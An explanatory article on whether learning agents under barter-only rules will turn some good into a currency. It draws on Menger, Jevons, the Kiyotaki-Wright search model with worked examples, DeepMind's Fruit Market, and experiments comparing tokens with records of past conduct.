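# Will Learning Agents Invent Their Own Currencies? How to Judge and Design Barter-Only Rules

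## Barter, money and barter-only rules

Barter is the direct exchange of one good or service for another, without money. Some designers of multi-agent systems, in which many computer programs (agents) act in a shared environment, let the agents swap goods but supply no currency, or forbid one. Such a barter-only rule is easy to write, but it is harder to predict whether it will hold, because agents that learn from experience may start to treat some ordinary good as money. A designer who relies on there being no money needs to judge beforehand how likely that is.

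An example with three traders shows how it could happen. Ann has apples and wants chickens. Ben has chickens and wants an electric toothbrush. Cleo has a toothbrush and wants apples. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both, because in each pair only one has what the other wants. Rohit and Imas use the same goods in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* to explain why human markets need money. The Austrian economist Carl Menger had described the circle in 1892 in *On the Origins of Money*, where he concluded that such exchanges would usually not take place under barter alone.

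Ann can solve it, though, by trading her apples to Cleo for the toothbrush, which she has no use for, and then trading the toothbrush to Ben for the chickens. After these two swaps, all three have what they wanted. Ben could instead take the apples from Ann and trade them to Cleo, or Cleo could take the chickens from Ben and trade them to Ann. Any of the three goods can be the one someone accepts only to trade away, depending on who makes the extra trade.

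### The vocabulary of trade

When two traders meet and each has what the other wants, economists call it a double coincidence of wants. The phrase goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, whose *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875) describes a hunter who has plenty of game and needs ammunition, but finds that the people with ammunition already have all the game they can eat. Ann's detour is indirect trade, because she accepts a good she does not want in order to trade it for one she does.

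A medium of exchange is an object that traders widely accept in order to trade it on rather than use it, so a toothbrush does not become money through a single indirect trade. If the object is also useful in itself, it is commodity money. Jevons retells a story from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who travelled through islands of the Malay Archipelago that had no proper currency. When a fish seller did not like what Wallace's party offered, the party went without dinner, so it made sense to keep a stock of knives, cloth, arrack (a spirit) and sago cakes in the hope that one of them would suit. Wallace was already holding goods in order to trade them away. If the sellers had begun to accept knives whether or not they needed one, knives would have been commodity money.

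A token is an object with no use of its own that traders may still accept. *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* (Kiyotaki, 1992) explains that people accept such an object by convention, because others accept it, and that its physical nature matters less, although an object that is very costly to hold will fail. An IOU is a promise to deliver something later. Ben might give Ann his chickens today in return for her promise of a toothbrush next week. If Cleo will accept that promise from Ben as payment for something else, the promise has begun to work like money too.

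Money also serves as a common measure of value. Jevons calculates that 100 goods have 4,950 exchange ratios, one for each pair, but 99 prices are enough if everyone quotes prices in a single good. Economists call that good a numeraire. Traders may quote prices in the numeraire but pay with another good.

### Agents that learn

A learning agent is a program whose behaviour changes with its experience. In reinforcement learning, which researchers have used to build many trading agents, the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose Ann is such an agent, chickens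 bring a reward of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Swapping for the toothbrush brings her no immediate reward. If the swap leads to chickens five steps later, its value to her at the start is about 5.9, so training can teach her to make it.

An agent has to stumble on indirect trade before it can learn it. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already occurs occasionally, but is poor at producing behaviour that never occurs by chance. Agents commonly explore by taking a random action with some small probability and the best action they know otherwise. With 28 possible actions and a random choice one time in ten, a particular unfamiliar action comes up about once in 280 steps, and a particular pair of them in succession about once in 78,400. Indirect trade needs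 at least two swaps, each with a willing partner.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once by trial and error from the rewards each receives, so the best action for each agent changes as the others learn. For example, taking a toothbrush to trade with Ben is worthwhile only if Ben has learned to accept toothbrushes. Agents built on language models, by contrast, have learned from a great deal of human writing about money before their first trade, though this doesn't mean they will use money when they trade.

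### What a barter-only rule forbids

Fruit Market, an environment that Johanson and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, is a fairly strict example of barter-only rules. Ten players move around a map, pick apples and bananas, and eat them or trade them. Half are Apple Farmers. At each timestep, they have a 100% chance of harvesting a ripe apple tree and a 5% chance of harvesting a ripe banana tree, but they get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and only 1 for an apple. The other half are Banana Farmers, for whom these chances and rewards are reversed. A player trades by posting an offer such as "give 1 apple for 2 bananas", with at most three of each fruit. When two players within four tiles of each other have compatible offers, the environment swaps the goods in a single step.

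The simplest barter-only rule is to include no currency object. Fruit Market, for example, has only two fruits to trade. Johanson and colleagues left money out because they did not want to build in that piece of human knowledge, and because they hoped that agents in later versions with more goods might adopt one of them as a numeraire on their own. They contrast their design with the *AI Economist* of Zheng and colleagues (2020), in which agents buy and sell wood and stone for coins and are rewarded just for holding coins. Leaving out the coin removes the official money but does not prevent agents from using another good as money.

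A designer can also make a simultaneous swap the only trading action. Fruit Market players cannot give fruit away, drop it for someone to pick up, or take a partner's goods without giving anything in return. This prevents lending as well as theft, because an agent cannot give an apple today in exchange for a banana tomorrow.

Other rules ban trade in particular objects, such as gems that never decay. Menger listed political and social limits on exchange among the things that determine how easily a good sells, so a ban should make the banned object a worse candidate for money, but agents can still trade the next most saleable good.

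Finally, a designer may block credit and transfers. In their experiments with language-model agents, Rohit and Imas first let the agents barter, then introduced IOUs as a separate condition. File-sharing networks show why it matters whether credit can be transferred. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) describes BitTorrent as barter, since people downloading the same file trade the pieces they are missing. In eMule, each user's program records who has supplied it with files and serves those users first. This is a kind of credit, but a user cannot spend credit earned with one partner on a file from another, so it cannot circulate as money.

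Fruit Market combines these restrictions, with no coin, gifts or loans. It also gives its agents little reason to look for a medium of exchange, because an Apple Farmer and a Banana Farmer who meet with fruit to spare already have a double coincidence of wants. The fact that the agents did not adopt a numeraire there is therefore weak evidence about whether agents would adopt one in a market with three or more goods.

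### Why designers want one

Barter-only rules are appealing partly because they are simple, with no prices to set and no mint to run. A researcher who wants to see which trading habits agents develop on their own also has a good reason not to give them a currency. For use outside research, *A Case for a Currencyless Economy Based on Bartering with Smart Contracts* (2020) proposes direct swaps between people, carried out through programs on a decentralised network, as a complement to ordinary trade. The main attraction of this scheme is independence from banks.

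Artificial currencies also have problems that a designer may prefer to avoid. In the model that Kash and colleagues analyse, users earn a unit of scrip, a currency valid only inside the system, for each job they do for someone else, and they volunteer only while they hold less than a threshold amount. If there is too much scrip, everyone reaches their threshold and nobody volunteers. A companion paper, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (2012), shows that performance is best when the money supply is just below a critical amount, above which the system can collapse completely. The designer therefore has to choose between efficiency and a margin of safety. Hoarders complicate this choice because they keep scrip out of circulation.

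An economy without currency has no money supply to mismanage, but agents can still hoard any durable good. In *The Theory of Money and Credit*, the economist Ludwig von Mises argues that once a good becomes a general medium of exchange, people begin to store it in preference to other goods. A rule that aims to limit hoarding therefore depends on no good taking on that role.

A drawback of a barter-only rule is that it removes the information money provides. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on a task. They earn more when their actions help, and may drop out of the system if they keep losing money. The balances show which agents are useful, so a designer who removes money has to find that out some other way.

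Some designers care most about keeping the agents' economy away from the human one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call an agent economy permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the economy outside, and vice versa. They separately consider whether people build an agent economy intentionally or it emerges as agents come into wide use. They worry that a failure among AI agents could spread to the human economy if the agent economy were permeable. Such a failure could resemble the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off.

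Tomašev and colleagues suggest exploring special currencies for agents to insulate everything else from agents' rapid dealings. They do not recommend barter. They also doubt that anyone can seal such an economy completely, or would want to, since an agent economy with no contact with people would be useless to people. A barter-only rule might provide the same insulation, but it has the same limit, because agents that act for people connect their market to the outside world. In *Project Deal*, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a marketplace and had to work out what their humans wanted. In a market like that, the people they represent already have money.

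### A swap for use and a swap for resale

According to Jevons, a sale differs from barter because the recipient of one of the two articles intends to hold it only briefly, until a second exchange. Mises also uses the trader's purpose to distinguish direct from indirect exchange. A record of trades does not show that purpose. When Ann gives Cleo apples for a toothbrush, the entry is the same whether Ann plans to use the toothbrush or trade it again.

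So a currency can arise even when every trade obeys a barter-only rule. Suppose several agents hold goods that are hard to trade, and each swaps them for a good that more agents will accept. Agents who have no use for that good now want it too, which makes it even easier to pass on and gives the next agent a better reason to accept it. Menger held that human traders arrived at money this way, each following their own interest, "without convention, without legal compulsion". In a formal model by Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright, presented in *On money as a medium of exchange* (1989), goods also become commodity money without anyone appointing them.

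Some agents in Fruit Market have already learned a simpler kind of resale. When fruit prices differed between regions, they carried fruit from where it was cheap to where it was expensive. They made the same offers as agents who ate what they received.

An observer can better judge why agents accept an object by following it through several trades. If toothbrushes keep changing hands and nobody uses them, agents are probably acquiring them to resell, though any one holder may just have changed their mind. A rule to prevent resale would have to limit what agents may keep or pass on, which would also hinder ordinary trade.

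None of this makes a currency inevitable. The language-model agents that Rohit and Imas tested could say that money was the sensible solution, but their IOUs did not turn into money.

### What counts as circumvention

People who ask whether agents will "circumvent" a barter-only rule may have any of three things in mind.

Agents may break the rule, and how easily they can do so depends on how it is implemented. If the software has no action for giving a gift, an agent can give one only by exploiting a bug. If the rule is just a sentence in a language model's instructions, the agent only has to disobey it.

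Agents may instead obey the rule and defeat its purpose. Kash and colleagues describe how this happened on Kazaa, a file-sharing network that rated its users by how much they uploaded relative to what they downloaded. New users started with an average rating so that they would not be at a disadvantage. People discovered that they could download freely until their rating fell, then delete their stored information and return as new users. Commodity money defeats a barter-only rule in a similar way. The agents swap goods for goods, as the rule permits, and end up with the currency it was meant to prevent.

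Agents may also settle outside the system. Two of them swap an apple for a banana in the market, but the main payment is made elsewhere, perhaps in dollars between their owners or in time on someone's computers. The market's record then shows at most an unusually generous trade. This is possible only in a permeable economy, and a tighter rule about apples would not prevent it.

How much each of these matters depends on the rule's purpose. Johanson and colleagues would be pleased to see their agents settle on a numeraire, which they say would be "a significant milestone for reinforcement learning agents". The same event is a failure for a designer who banned currency to prevent hoarding, even if every agent followed the rule. A designer who wants to insulate the agents from the human economy could probably accept them paying each other in bananas, as long as nobody outside the system will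 buy the bananas.

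## Working out whether indirect trade pays

Ann can get the chickens by trading for the toothbrush first, but then she has to hold it and hope to meet someone who wants it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much sooner it gets her the chickens and how burdensome it is to hold things she doesn't want. Menger's argument that traders gain by swapping hard-to-sell goods for more saleable ones relies on a similar comparison, but he put no numbers on it. In *On money as a medium of exchange*, Kiyotaki and Wright put numbers on it by describing a market small enough to solve exactly.

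Their market also has about the strictest barter-only rule a designer could write, yet some goods still become money. Two agents who meet can trade only by swapping one good for one good.

### The rules of the market

There are three types of agent, in equal numbers. Type 1 wants good 1 and makes good 2, type 2 wants good 2 and makes good 3, and type 3 wants good 3 and makes good 1. This is the same circle as Ann, Ben and Cleo's, but with many agents of each type.

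| Type | Trader | Wants | Makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben | toothbrushes (good 1) | chickens (good 2) |
| 2 | Ann | chickens (good 2) | apples (good 3) |
| 3 | Cleo | apples (good 3) | toothbrushes (good 1) |

In Duffy's *Learning to Speculate* (2000), every agent starts each period with one unit of one good and is randomly paired with another agent. The two swap goods if both agree. An agent that gets the good it wants consumes it at once, gains utility $u$, and makes a new unit of its own product at no cost. Every agent then pays to store its good until the next period. Toothbrushes are the cheapest to store, chickens cost more because they need feed, and apples cost the most because they need refrigeration, so $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$. Agents cannot look up each other's past trades or enforce promises, which rules out credit.

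When everyone holds what they made, no two agents want to consume each other's goods, so nobody would ever trade if they all refused goods they did not want to consume. Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2017), in *Liquidity*, check all eight combinations of fixed strategies for the three types and find that universal refusal is never an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no agent could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. So as long as storing goods is not too burdensome for trade to be worthwhile, agents in this market who act in their own interest will use at least one medium of exchange.

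Two of the three types have an easy decision. An Ann with apples should take a toothbrush if a Cleo offers one, because toothbrushes cost less to store than apples and every Ben will accept them. A Cleo with a toothbrush should refuse a chicken, which costs more to store and is no easier to trade for apples. Both follow a fundamental strategy, which means accepting an unwanted good only if it costs less to store than the good given up.

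Ben has the hard decision. He has a chicken and wants a toothbrush, but the Cleos, who make toothbrushes, will take apples and not chickens. An Ann who has apples will gladly swap them for his chicken, but he then has to pay to refrigerate them until he meets a Cleo. Taking the apples is a speculative strategy, because Ben accepts a good that he doesn't want and that costs more to store than his chicken, in order to trade it on more easily.

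### Which goods the agents end up holding

How marketable apples are depends on what everyone else is holding, which depends on how everyone trades. In *Money Search*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Guerrieri deals with this by guessing the agents' strategies, working out the holdings that would result, and checking whether any agent would want to deviate.

Let $p_1$ be the share of Bens who still hold their own product, chickens. Likewise, $p_2$ is the share of Anns who still hold their apples, and $p_3$ is the share of Cleos who still hold their toothbrushes. Cleos never accept chickens, so $p_3 = 1$ throughout.

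Start with the guess that Bens refuse apples. They then always have chickens, so $p_1 = 1$, and only the Anns' holdings vary. An Ann with apples meets a Cleo one time in three and leaves with a toothbrush. An Ann with a toothbrush meets a Ben one time in three, gets a chicken, consumes it and makes new apples. In a steady state, as many Anns must switch from apples to toothbrushes as switch back:

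$$\frac{p_2}{3} = \frac{1-p_2}{3}, \quad \text{so } p_2 = 0.5.$$

The holdings under fundamental play are therefore $p = (1, 0.5, 1)$. At any time, half the Anns are carrying toothbrushes from the Cleos to the Bens, and toothbrushes are the only medium of exchange.

If Bens accept apples, their holdings vary too. A Ben with a chicken switches to apples when he meets an Ann who has them, and returns to chickens after he meets a Cleo, gets his toothbrush and makes a new chicken. The Anns still pick up toothbrushes from the Cleos, but an Ann with a toothbrush can now get a chicken only from a Ben who still has one. Dividing out the one-in-three meeting chance leaves two balances:

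$$p_1 p_2 = 1 - p_1, \qquad p_2 = (1-p_2)\,p_1.$$

The first equation gives $p_1 = 1/(1+p_2)$. Substituting that into the second gives $p_2^2 + 2p_2 - 1 = 0$, so $p_2 = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$ and $p_1 = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$. About 29% of Bens now hold apples, and the market has two media of exchange: toothbrushes, which have the lowest storage cost, and apples, which have the highest.

If agents' strategies stay fixed, the goods they start with do not affect the holdings they eventually settle into. *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money* (Bonetto and Iacopetta, 2018) proves that in a continuous-time version of the model without tokens, holdings converge to a single steady state from any starting point.

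### When Ben should take the apples

A Ben with a chicken can get a toothbrush only from an Ann who is carrying one. His chance of meeting her next period is $(1-p_2)/3$. A Ben with apples can get a toothbrush only from a Cleo, because Anns with toothbrushes do not want apples back, and his chance of that is $p_3/3$. The difference between these chances is the extra marketability of apples. Ben should accept them if the extra storage cost is less than the extra chance of a toothbrush times its discounted utility:

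$$c_3 - c_2 < \frac{p_3 - (1-p_2)}{3}\,\beta u,$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor per period.

This test covers only the next meeting, which is enough even though Ben could be stuck with the apples for a long time, because if he fails to trade them, he faces the same comparison again next period. Let $D$ be the value of holding apples minus the value of holding a chicken, and let $G$ be the one-period gain, which is the right-hand side of the test minus the left. In a steady state, $D = G + kD$, where $k$ is a positive number below 1 that reflects discounting and the chance that Ben's present choice still matters next period. Hence $D = G/(1-k)$, so $D$ is positive exactly when $G$ is.

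With $u = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, a Ben gains $0.5/3 \times 0.9 = 0.150$ per period from apples, before accounting for storage, if no other Ben accepts them. If all the others accept them, he gains only $0.414/3 \times 0.9 \approx 0.124$, because more Anns are then carrying toothbrushes and he is more likely to find one who will take his chicken.

These two numbers are the cut-offs. The table applies them to three storage-cost gaps, assuming that toothbrushes and chickens cost almost nothing to store.

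| Extra cost of storing apples | If no other Ben accepts apples | If every other Ben accepts apples | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | accept (0.150 > 0.05) | accept (0.124 > 0.05) | all Bens accept |
| 0.13 | accept (0.150 > 0.13) | refuse (0.124 < 0.13) | some accept |
| 0.20 | refuse (0.150 < 0.20) | refuse (0.124 < 0.20) | all Bens refuse |

At 0.13 there is no equilibrium in which all Bens do the same thing all the time. If none accept apples, each would gain by starting to, and if all accept them, each would gain by stopping. Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *More on money as a medium of exchange*, fill this gap with a mixed strategy, in which agents accept apples with some probability. They divide the cost gap by $\beta u/3$ to get $\delta$, and show that the probability is

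$$s = \frac{1-2\delta}{\delta^2}.$$

A gap of 0.13 gives $\delta \approx 0.433$ and $s \approx 0.71$. Either each Ben accepts apples 71% of the time, or 71% of Bens always accept them and the rest never do. At this level, the gain from holding apples is exactly 0.13, so a Ben is indifferent between accepting and refusing them.

Partial acceptance in a test run might therefore be an equilibrium rather than a sign that the agents are still learning. Acceptance could also fluctuate without any change in the market. Kehoe and colleagues construct equilibria in which Bens accept apples in one period and refuse them in the next, and others that repeat every three periods. The two-period cycle requires a narrow range of costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap has to be about 0.134.

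The cut-offs also depend on how many agents there are of each type. Suppose half the agents are Cleos and the rest are split equally between Anns and Bens. A Ben with apples now meets a willing Cleo every other period, and the same calculation gives cut-offs of about 0.29 and 0.30, up from 0.124 and 0.150. Bens who refused apples at a gap of 0.20 would now accept them. A designer who adds agents of one type may therefore create a second medium without changing the trading rules.

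This could also happen without the designer's help if types that earn more become more common, as in a version by Wright that Lagos and colleagues describe. Cleos do best under fundamental play because they make the good that is easiest to store and trade. As Cleos multiply, Bens meet them more often, until speculation is the only equilibrium.

### What a second medium is worth

Circulating apples lets everyone consume more often, including those who aren't Bens. When only toothbrushes circulate, a Ben's chance of consuming in a given period is his chance of meeting an Ann with a toothbrush, which is $0.5/3 \approx 0.167$. When apples circulate too, he has a 0.195 chance of getting a toothbrush when he holds a chicken, which is 70.7% of the time, and a 0.333 chance when he holds apples, which is the other 29.3%. His overall chance of consuming is then 0.236. The figures for Anns and Cleos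 are the same, so everyone consumes about once every 4.2 periods instead of once every six.

So a designer who stopped apples from circulating, but not toothbrushes, would cut consumption by 29%. Stopping both would cut it to zero.

Self-interested agents do not always adopt a second medium when it would benefit everyone. At a gap of 0.20, for example, all Bens refuse apples. Under this fundamental play, a Ben's average payoff per period is 0.150, ignoring the small storage cost of chickens. If all Bens accepted apples, each would gain 0.212 from consumption and lose 0.059 to extra storage, leaving 0.153. That is slightly better for the Bens and much better for the Anns and Cleos, who would also consume more often. But a Ben who refused apples while the others accepted them would get 0.176, so the Bens would not all keep accepting them. *On money as a medium of exchange* finds more generally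 that equilibria in these markets need not be efficient. Agents trained to maximise their joint reward might therefore adopt a medium that agents trained on their own rewards would reject.

High storage costs can end trade. At a gap of 0.20, an Ann holds apples half the time, and storing them takes an average of 0.10 per period out of her discounted consumption gain of 0.15. If the storage cost of apples were much higher, she would do better to throw them away and stop trading, as Kehoe and colleagues note for storage costs in general.

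### When beliefs decide which goods become money

With the storage costs used so far, each gap leads to one outcome as long as all agents of a type behave alike. That changes if chickens have the lowest storage cost, followed by toothbrushes and then apples. Economists call this ordering Model B and the original Model A. The 1989 paper gets Model B by changing who makes what, but Lagos and colleagues get it more simply by reordering the costs.

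If chickens cost 0.01 to store, toothbrushes 0.04 and apples 0.07, there are two equilibria in which all agents of the same type follow the same fixed strategy.

In the fundamental equilibrium, Cleos accept chickens. A Ben can then take his chicken to a Cleo and get a toothbrush directly, so he has no reason to hold apples. The Cleo takes the chicken to an Ann, who has apples and wants chickens. Toothbrushes and chickens serve as money.

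In the speculative equilibrium, toothbrushes and apples serve as money, but chickens do not, even though they cost the least to store. Cleos keep their toothbrushes and refuse chickens, so Bens need apples to trade with them and accept apples from Anns. Cleos then have a good reason to refuse chickens, because Bens now hold some of the apples Cleos want and will trade them for a toothbrush but not for a chicken. Keeping the toothbrush raises a Cleo's chance of getting apples by about 0.098 per period, which is worth 0.088 after discounting, and adds only 0.03 in storage costs.

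Each set of strategies makes sense for an agent if the others follow it. A designer who knows every storage cost and what every agent wants therefore still cannot predict which equilibrium will occur without knowing what the agents expect of each other. Consumption is 0.236 per period in both equilibria, but different agents bear the storage costs. Anns prefer the speculative equilibrium because Bens take the apples from them. Lagos and colleagues point out more generally that producers may want their own good to serve as money even when another would be less costly to use, and compare this to historical disputes over gold and silver.

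With more goods there may be more equilibria, but Aiyagari and Wallace (1991) prove in *Existence of Steady States With Positive Consumption in the Kiyotaki-Wright Model* that, for any number of goods, there is a steady state in which everyone accepts an object with the lowest storage cost. It makes sense to check that object first, though agents may settle on something else, as in Model B.

Renero (1999), in *Does and Should a Commodity Medium of Exchange Have Relatively Low Storage Costs?*, constructs an equilibrium that reverses the expected ranking: all agents randomise, and the goods that cost more to store are more widely accepted. This is because an agent can be indifferent between two goods only if the one that costs more to store is easier to trade. When storage costs are nearly equal, everyone is better off in this equilibrium than in the alternatives.

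Beliefs can sustain only some outcomes. Kehoe and colleagues prove that for almost all storage costs the number of steady states is finite, so a designer may be able to list them all in a small market. The path to a steady state is harder to predict. In one of their examples, where storage costs differ between types of agent as well as between goods, a range of opening strategies is consistent with equilibrium from the same initial holdings, so two runs of an identical market could look quite different early on.

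### Checking a design

Before estimating any costs, a designer can check whether agents have a reason to trade indirectly at all.

- Agents specialise, and their wants form a loop. Draw an arrow from each type of agent to the type that makes what it wants. If the arrows run both ways between pairs, as they do between the farmers in Fruit Market, direct swaps are enough. A loop of three or more gives agents a reason to accept things they don't want.
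- At least one good keeps until the next meeting. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, assume that agents must consume goods as soon as they are made, which prevents any of those goods from becoming a medium of exchange. Storage costs include decay and the use of scarce inventory space, as well as any explicit fee.
- Agents meet repeatedly and care about later meetings. The cut-offs are proportional to $\beta$, so lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces them to about 0.07 and 0.08. A chance that the market will close has the same effect as discounting. In the last period, Ben should never take the apples.
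- Agents may pass on goods they did not make. If Ann can't resell a toothbrush, it is worthless to her. In a three-way loop, a resale ban that works therefore stops all trade.

If these conditions hold, the designer can estimate the storage costs and holdings and apply Ben's test to each good that an agent might accept for resale. The test shows which goods would be worth accepting for an agent that understands the market, but not whether an agent will discover this for itself.

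The arithmetic may not hold in markets with looser rules. Every swap in the model is one for one, so there are no prices, and Ben cannot win over a reluctant Cleo by offering two chickens for a toothbrush. Lagos and colleagues trace how later models, starting with Shi and with Trejos and Wright in 1995, made goods divisible and let agents bargain over quantities. Where agents can bargain, a good that is costly to store might still circulate at a discount. The model also limits each agent to one good, so Ben has to give up his only chicken to get apples. An agent with room for several goods could keep a few apples alongside its chickens and trade with whoever turned up.

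Random meetings affect Ben most. Lagos and colleagues describe a version by Corbae, Temzelides and Wright in which agents choose their partners. In one period the Anns swap apples for toothbrushes with the Cleos, while the Bens wait. In the next, the Anns take the toothbrushes to the Bens. Every agent consumes every second period, more than twice as often as in the random market with two media. The Bens have no reason to hold apples because they know the Anns will bring them toothbrushes. A search tool or noticeboard could therefore remove the demand for a second medium, but toothbrushes would still be money. Corbae and colleagues' result applies to Model A with equal numbers of each type. When Lagos and colleagues wrote their survey, nobody had established what happens in Model B.

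Letting agents choose their partners doesn't remove all uncertainty. In *The Art of Monetary Theory*, an earlier version of the survey, Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright (2014) point out that unpredictable changes in what agents want or can make can often have the same effect as random meetings. An agent that can always find the right partner today may still want to hold an easily traded good if it doesn't know what it will need tomorrow.

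## Checking whether the agents can manage without money

In Kiyotaki and Wright's market, agents needed a medium of exchange partly because they could not look up each other's past trades. Suppose a designer lets Ann, Ben and Cleo see a complete log and give goods away. Cleo can give Ben a toothbrush, Ben can give Ann chickens, and Ann can give Cleo apples. All three get what they want, and nobody has to hold a good they have no use for. They keep giving because the log would show a refusal, and the others would stop giving to anyone who refused.

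In *Money is Memory* (1996), the economist Narayana Kocherlakota proves that, in a large class of economies where agents cannot commit to future actions, agents with memory can achieve anything that agents with money can. He defines memory as an agent's knowledge of the full histories of everyone it has had direct or indirect contact with, and money as an object in fixed supply that nobody consumes or uses in production.

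Intuitively, a token mostly shows that its holder gave something to somebody earlier. A complete log shows this too, so agents can use it to work out who would be holding the tokens and treat each other accordingly. Tokens can't always replace a log, because they don't show, for example, whom their holder has refused.

### When money is essential

Economists call money essential if introducing it lets self-interested agents reach better outcomes. *Is Money Essential?* (Jiang, Norman and colleagues, 2024) lists the three usual conditions, all of which must hold for money to be essential.

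- Direct swaps leave some gains from trade unused, because traders often lack a double coincidence of wants.
- Agents cannot commit to future actions. If Ann, Ben and Cleo could bind themselves to give whenever asked, they would agree to do so and would need no tokens. A designer may be able to supply this commitment by having the software carry out promises automatically.
- Agents cannot find out enough about each other's past. Anonymity has this effect even if the log is perfect, since an agent that can return under a new name, as Kazaa's users did, has no past to look up.

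Most real logs are imperfect but still useful. Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996), in *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, study a public record that is updated with everyone's past actions with probability $p$ each period, so the average lag is $1/p$ periods. Money is inessential if the record is updated every period, and credit is impossible if it is never updated. Between these extremes, the best arrangement generally uses both money and credit.

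A simplified calculation gives an idea of how slow a record can be. Suppose that giving costs an agent 1 and receiving is worth 3, that each agent is equally likely to be the giver or the receiver in any period, and that nobody gives to an agent once its refusal is public. An agent that always gives can expect to gain 1 per period. An agent that starts refusing saves the cost of giving and continues to receive until the record catches up. Giving is worthwhile if

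$$-1 + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \;\ge\; \frac{1.5\,\beta(1-p)}{1-\beta(1-p)},$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average lag can be as long as 15 periods. With $\beta = 0.6$, it can be no longer than about 1.7 periods, so impatient agents need a much more current log.

A designer who wants the log to replace money should record refusals as well as completed trades. According to *Money versus memory*, a record of an agent's own very recent past can be enough for the best possible outcome if it includes both the agent's actions and its opportunities to trade. If it leaves out the opportunities, money can still be useful. An agent that gave nothing last week may have refused ten requests or received none, and a log of completed trades would look the same in both cases.

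Agents must also be able to act on what they read in the log. If the only trading action is a swap, as in Fruit Market, Cleo cannot give Ben a toothbrush just because his record is good. She has to take something in return, and if that is a chicken, she has to store it and trade it later. A rule against gifts can therefore leave agents needing money when the log would otherwise have removed that need.

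### Why people use tokens they could do without

Kocherlakota's result describes what agents could achieve with a log, but they may not achieve it. Experimenters have given people worthless tokens in settings where, in theory, people could do just as well without them.

In *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, Camera and Casari (2014) put 80 students into groups of four. In each period the software paired them at random and chose one person in each pair to own a good. If the owner kept it, both earned 8 points. If the owner gave it away, the owner earned 2 and the other person 20. After each period, there was a 93% chance of another. Nobody knew whom they were meeting or what that person had done before.

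Groups could still have reached full cooperation with a simple norm under which each person gives until they encounter a refusal, then refuses everyone. A single refusal would spread through the group and end all giving, so nobody would want to be the first to refuse. In practice, people without tokens gave 48.2% of the time, and only 4% of groups cooperated throughout.

Other groups also had four worthless tickets, which a receiver could hand to a giver. Nobody could hold more than two, so a ticket could not change hands if the receiver had none or the giver already had two. A group that gave only in return for tickets would therefore miss 42.8% of the possible gains in the long run. People still used the tickets, giving 61.4% of the time when a ticket could change hands and 12.5% when it could not. Overall, they gave 46.8% of the time, about the same as without tickets.

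The tickets did change who benefited. People who rarely gave earned less than similar people in groups without tickets, and people who often gave earned more. Camera and Casari argue that this is because tickets make punishment easy. Under the norm, everyone has to agree on how to respond to a refusal, which is hard for strangers who can't talk to each other. With tickets, someone who refuses doesn't get a ticket, and two people can trade help for tickets whatever the rest of the group does.

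People also seem to have wanted tickets for what they could get with them later. When a transfer was possible, givers with no tickets cooperated 69.8% of the time, compared with 49.0% for givers who already had one. If givers had only wanted to reward receivers for past generosity, their own ticket holdings should not have mattered.

Duffy and Puzzello (2013), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, found a clearer benefit from tokens. Their groups had 6 or 14 people, and a receiver could ask for any quantity of a good and offer any number of tokens for it. After each round of paired meetings, everyone could rebuild their token holdings in a central market. A norm of giving could have supported the ideal quantity of 6 units per meeting, while the equilibrium with money was 4 units, which gives about 95% of the ideal payoff.

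More than 95% of accepted proposals included tokens, and the average quantities were 4.2 units in the small groups and 3.5 in the large ones. But givers rejected about half of all proposals, so the small groups earned only 43% of the ideal payoff and the large groups only 31%. Groups without tokens exchanged small quantities as gifts and did significantly worse.

Neither experiment gave people a record of each other's conduct. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) compared tokens with such a record in *Money is more than memory*. People in groups of eight took turns as giver and receiver, and each session had five games, each with a different group. Some groups had four tokens. Others had a balance for each person, which rose by one when they gave and fell by one when they received. Some had both, and some had neither. The table shows how often people gave in the last game.

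| Available to the group | First-time participants | Experienced participants |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 29% |
| Balances | 60% | 55% |
| Tokens | 72% | 95% |
| Both | 62% | 86% |

The figures for experienced participants come from only one session of 24 people per condition, but the conditions rank in the same order in both columns. When people had both tokens and balances, they traded tokens for help and ignored the balances.

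According to Bigoni and colleagues, the difference arises because people can run out of tokens. Someone who never gives soon has none, and anyone who helps them gets nothing for it. Balances had no lower limit, so a free-rider could keep receiving help and go further into debt, while the helper still gained a point. In their model, free-riding becomes the better strategy once more than half the group will help people who have nothing left to pay with. They estimate that 45% of people behaved this way with balances, compared with 22% with tokens.

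An extra treatment supports this explanation. When people who had run out of tokens could create new ones, cooperation was lower than it was with balances. A designer who wants agents to rely on a ledger should therefore probably limit how far into debt they can go.

The balances revealed much less than the memory Kocherlakota describes, because people could see only whether a partner's balance was above zero. Bigoni and colleagues hid individual histories to keep the participants strangers. Their result therefore doesn't show that tokens would work better than a full log, in which agents could look up who had refused whom and who had kept helping free-riders.

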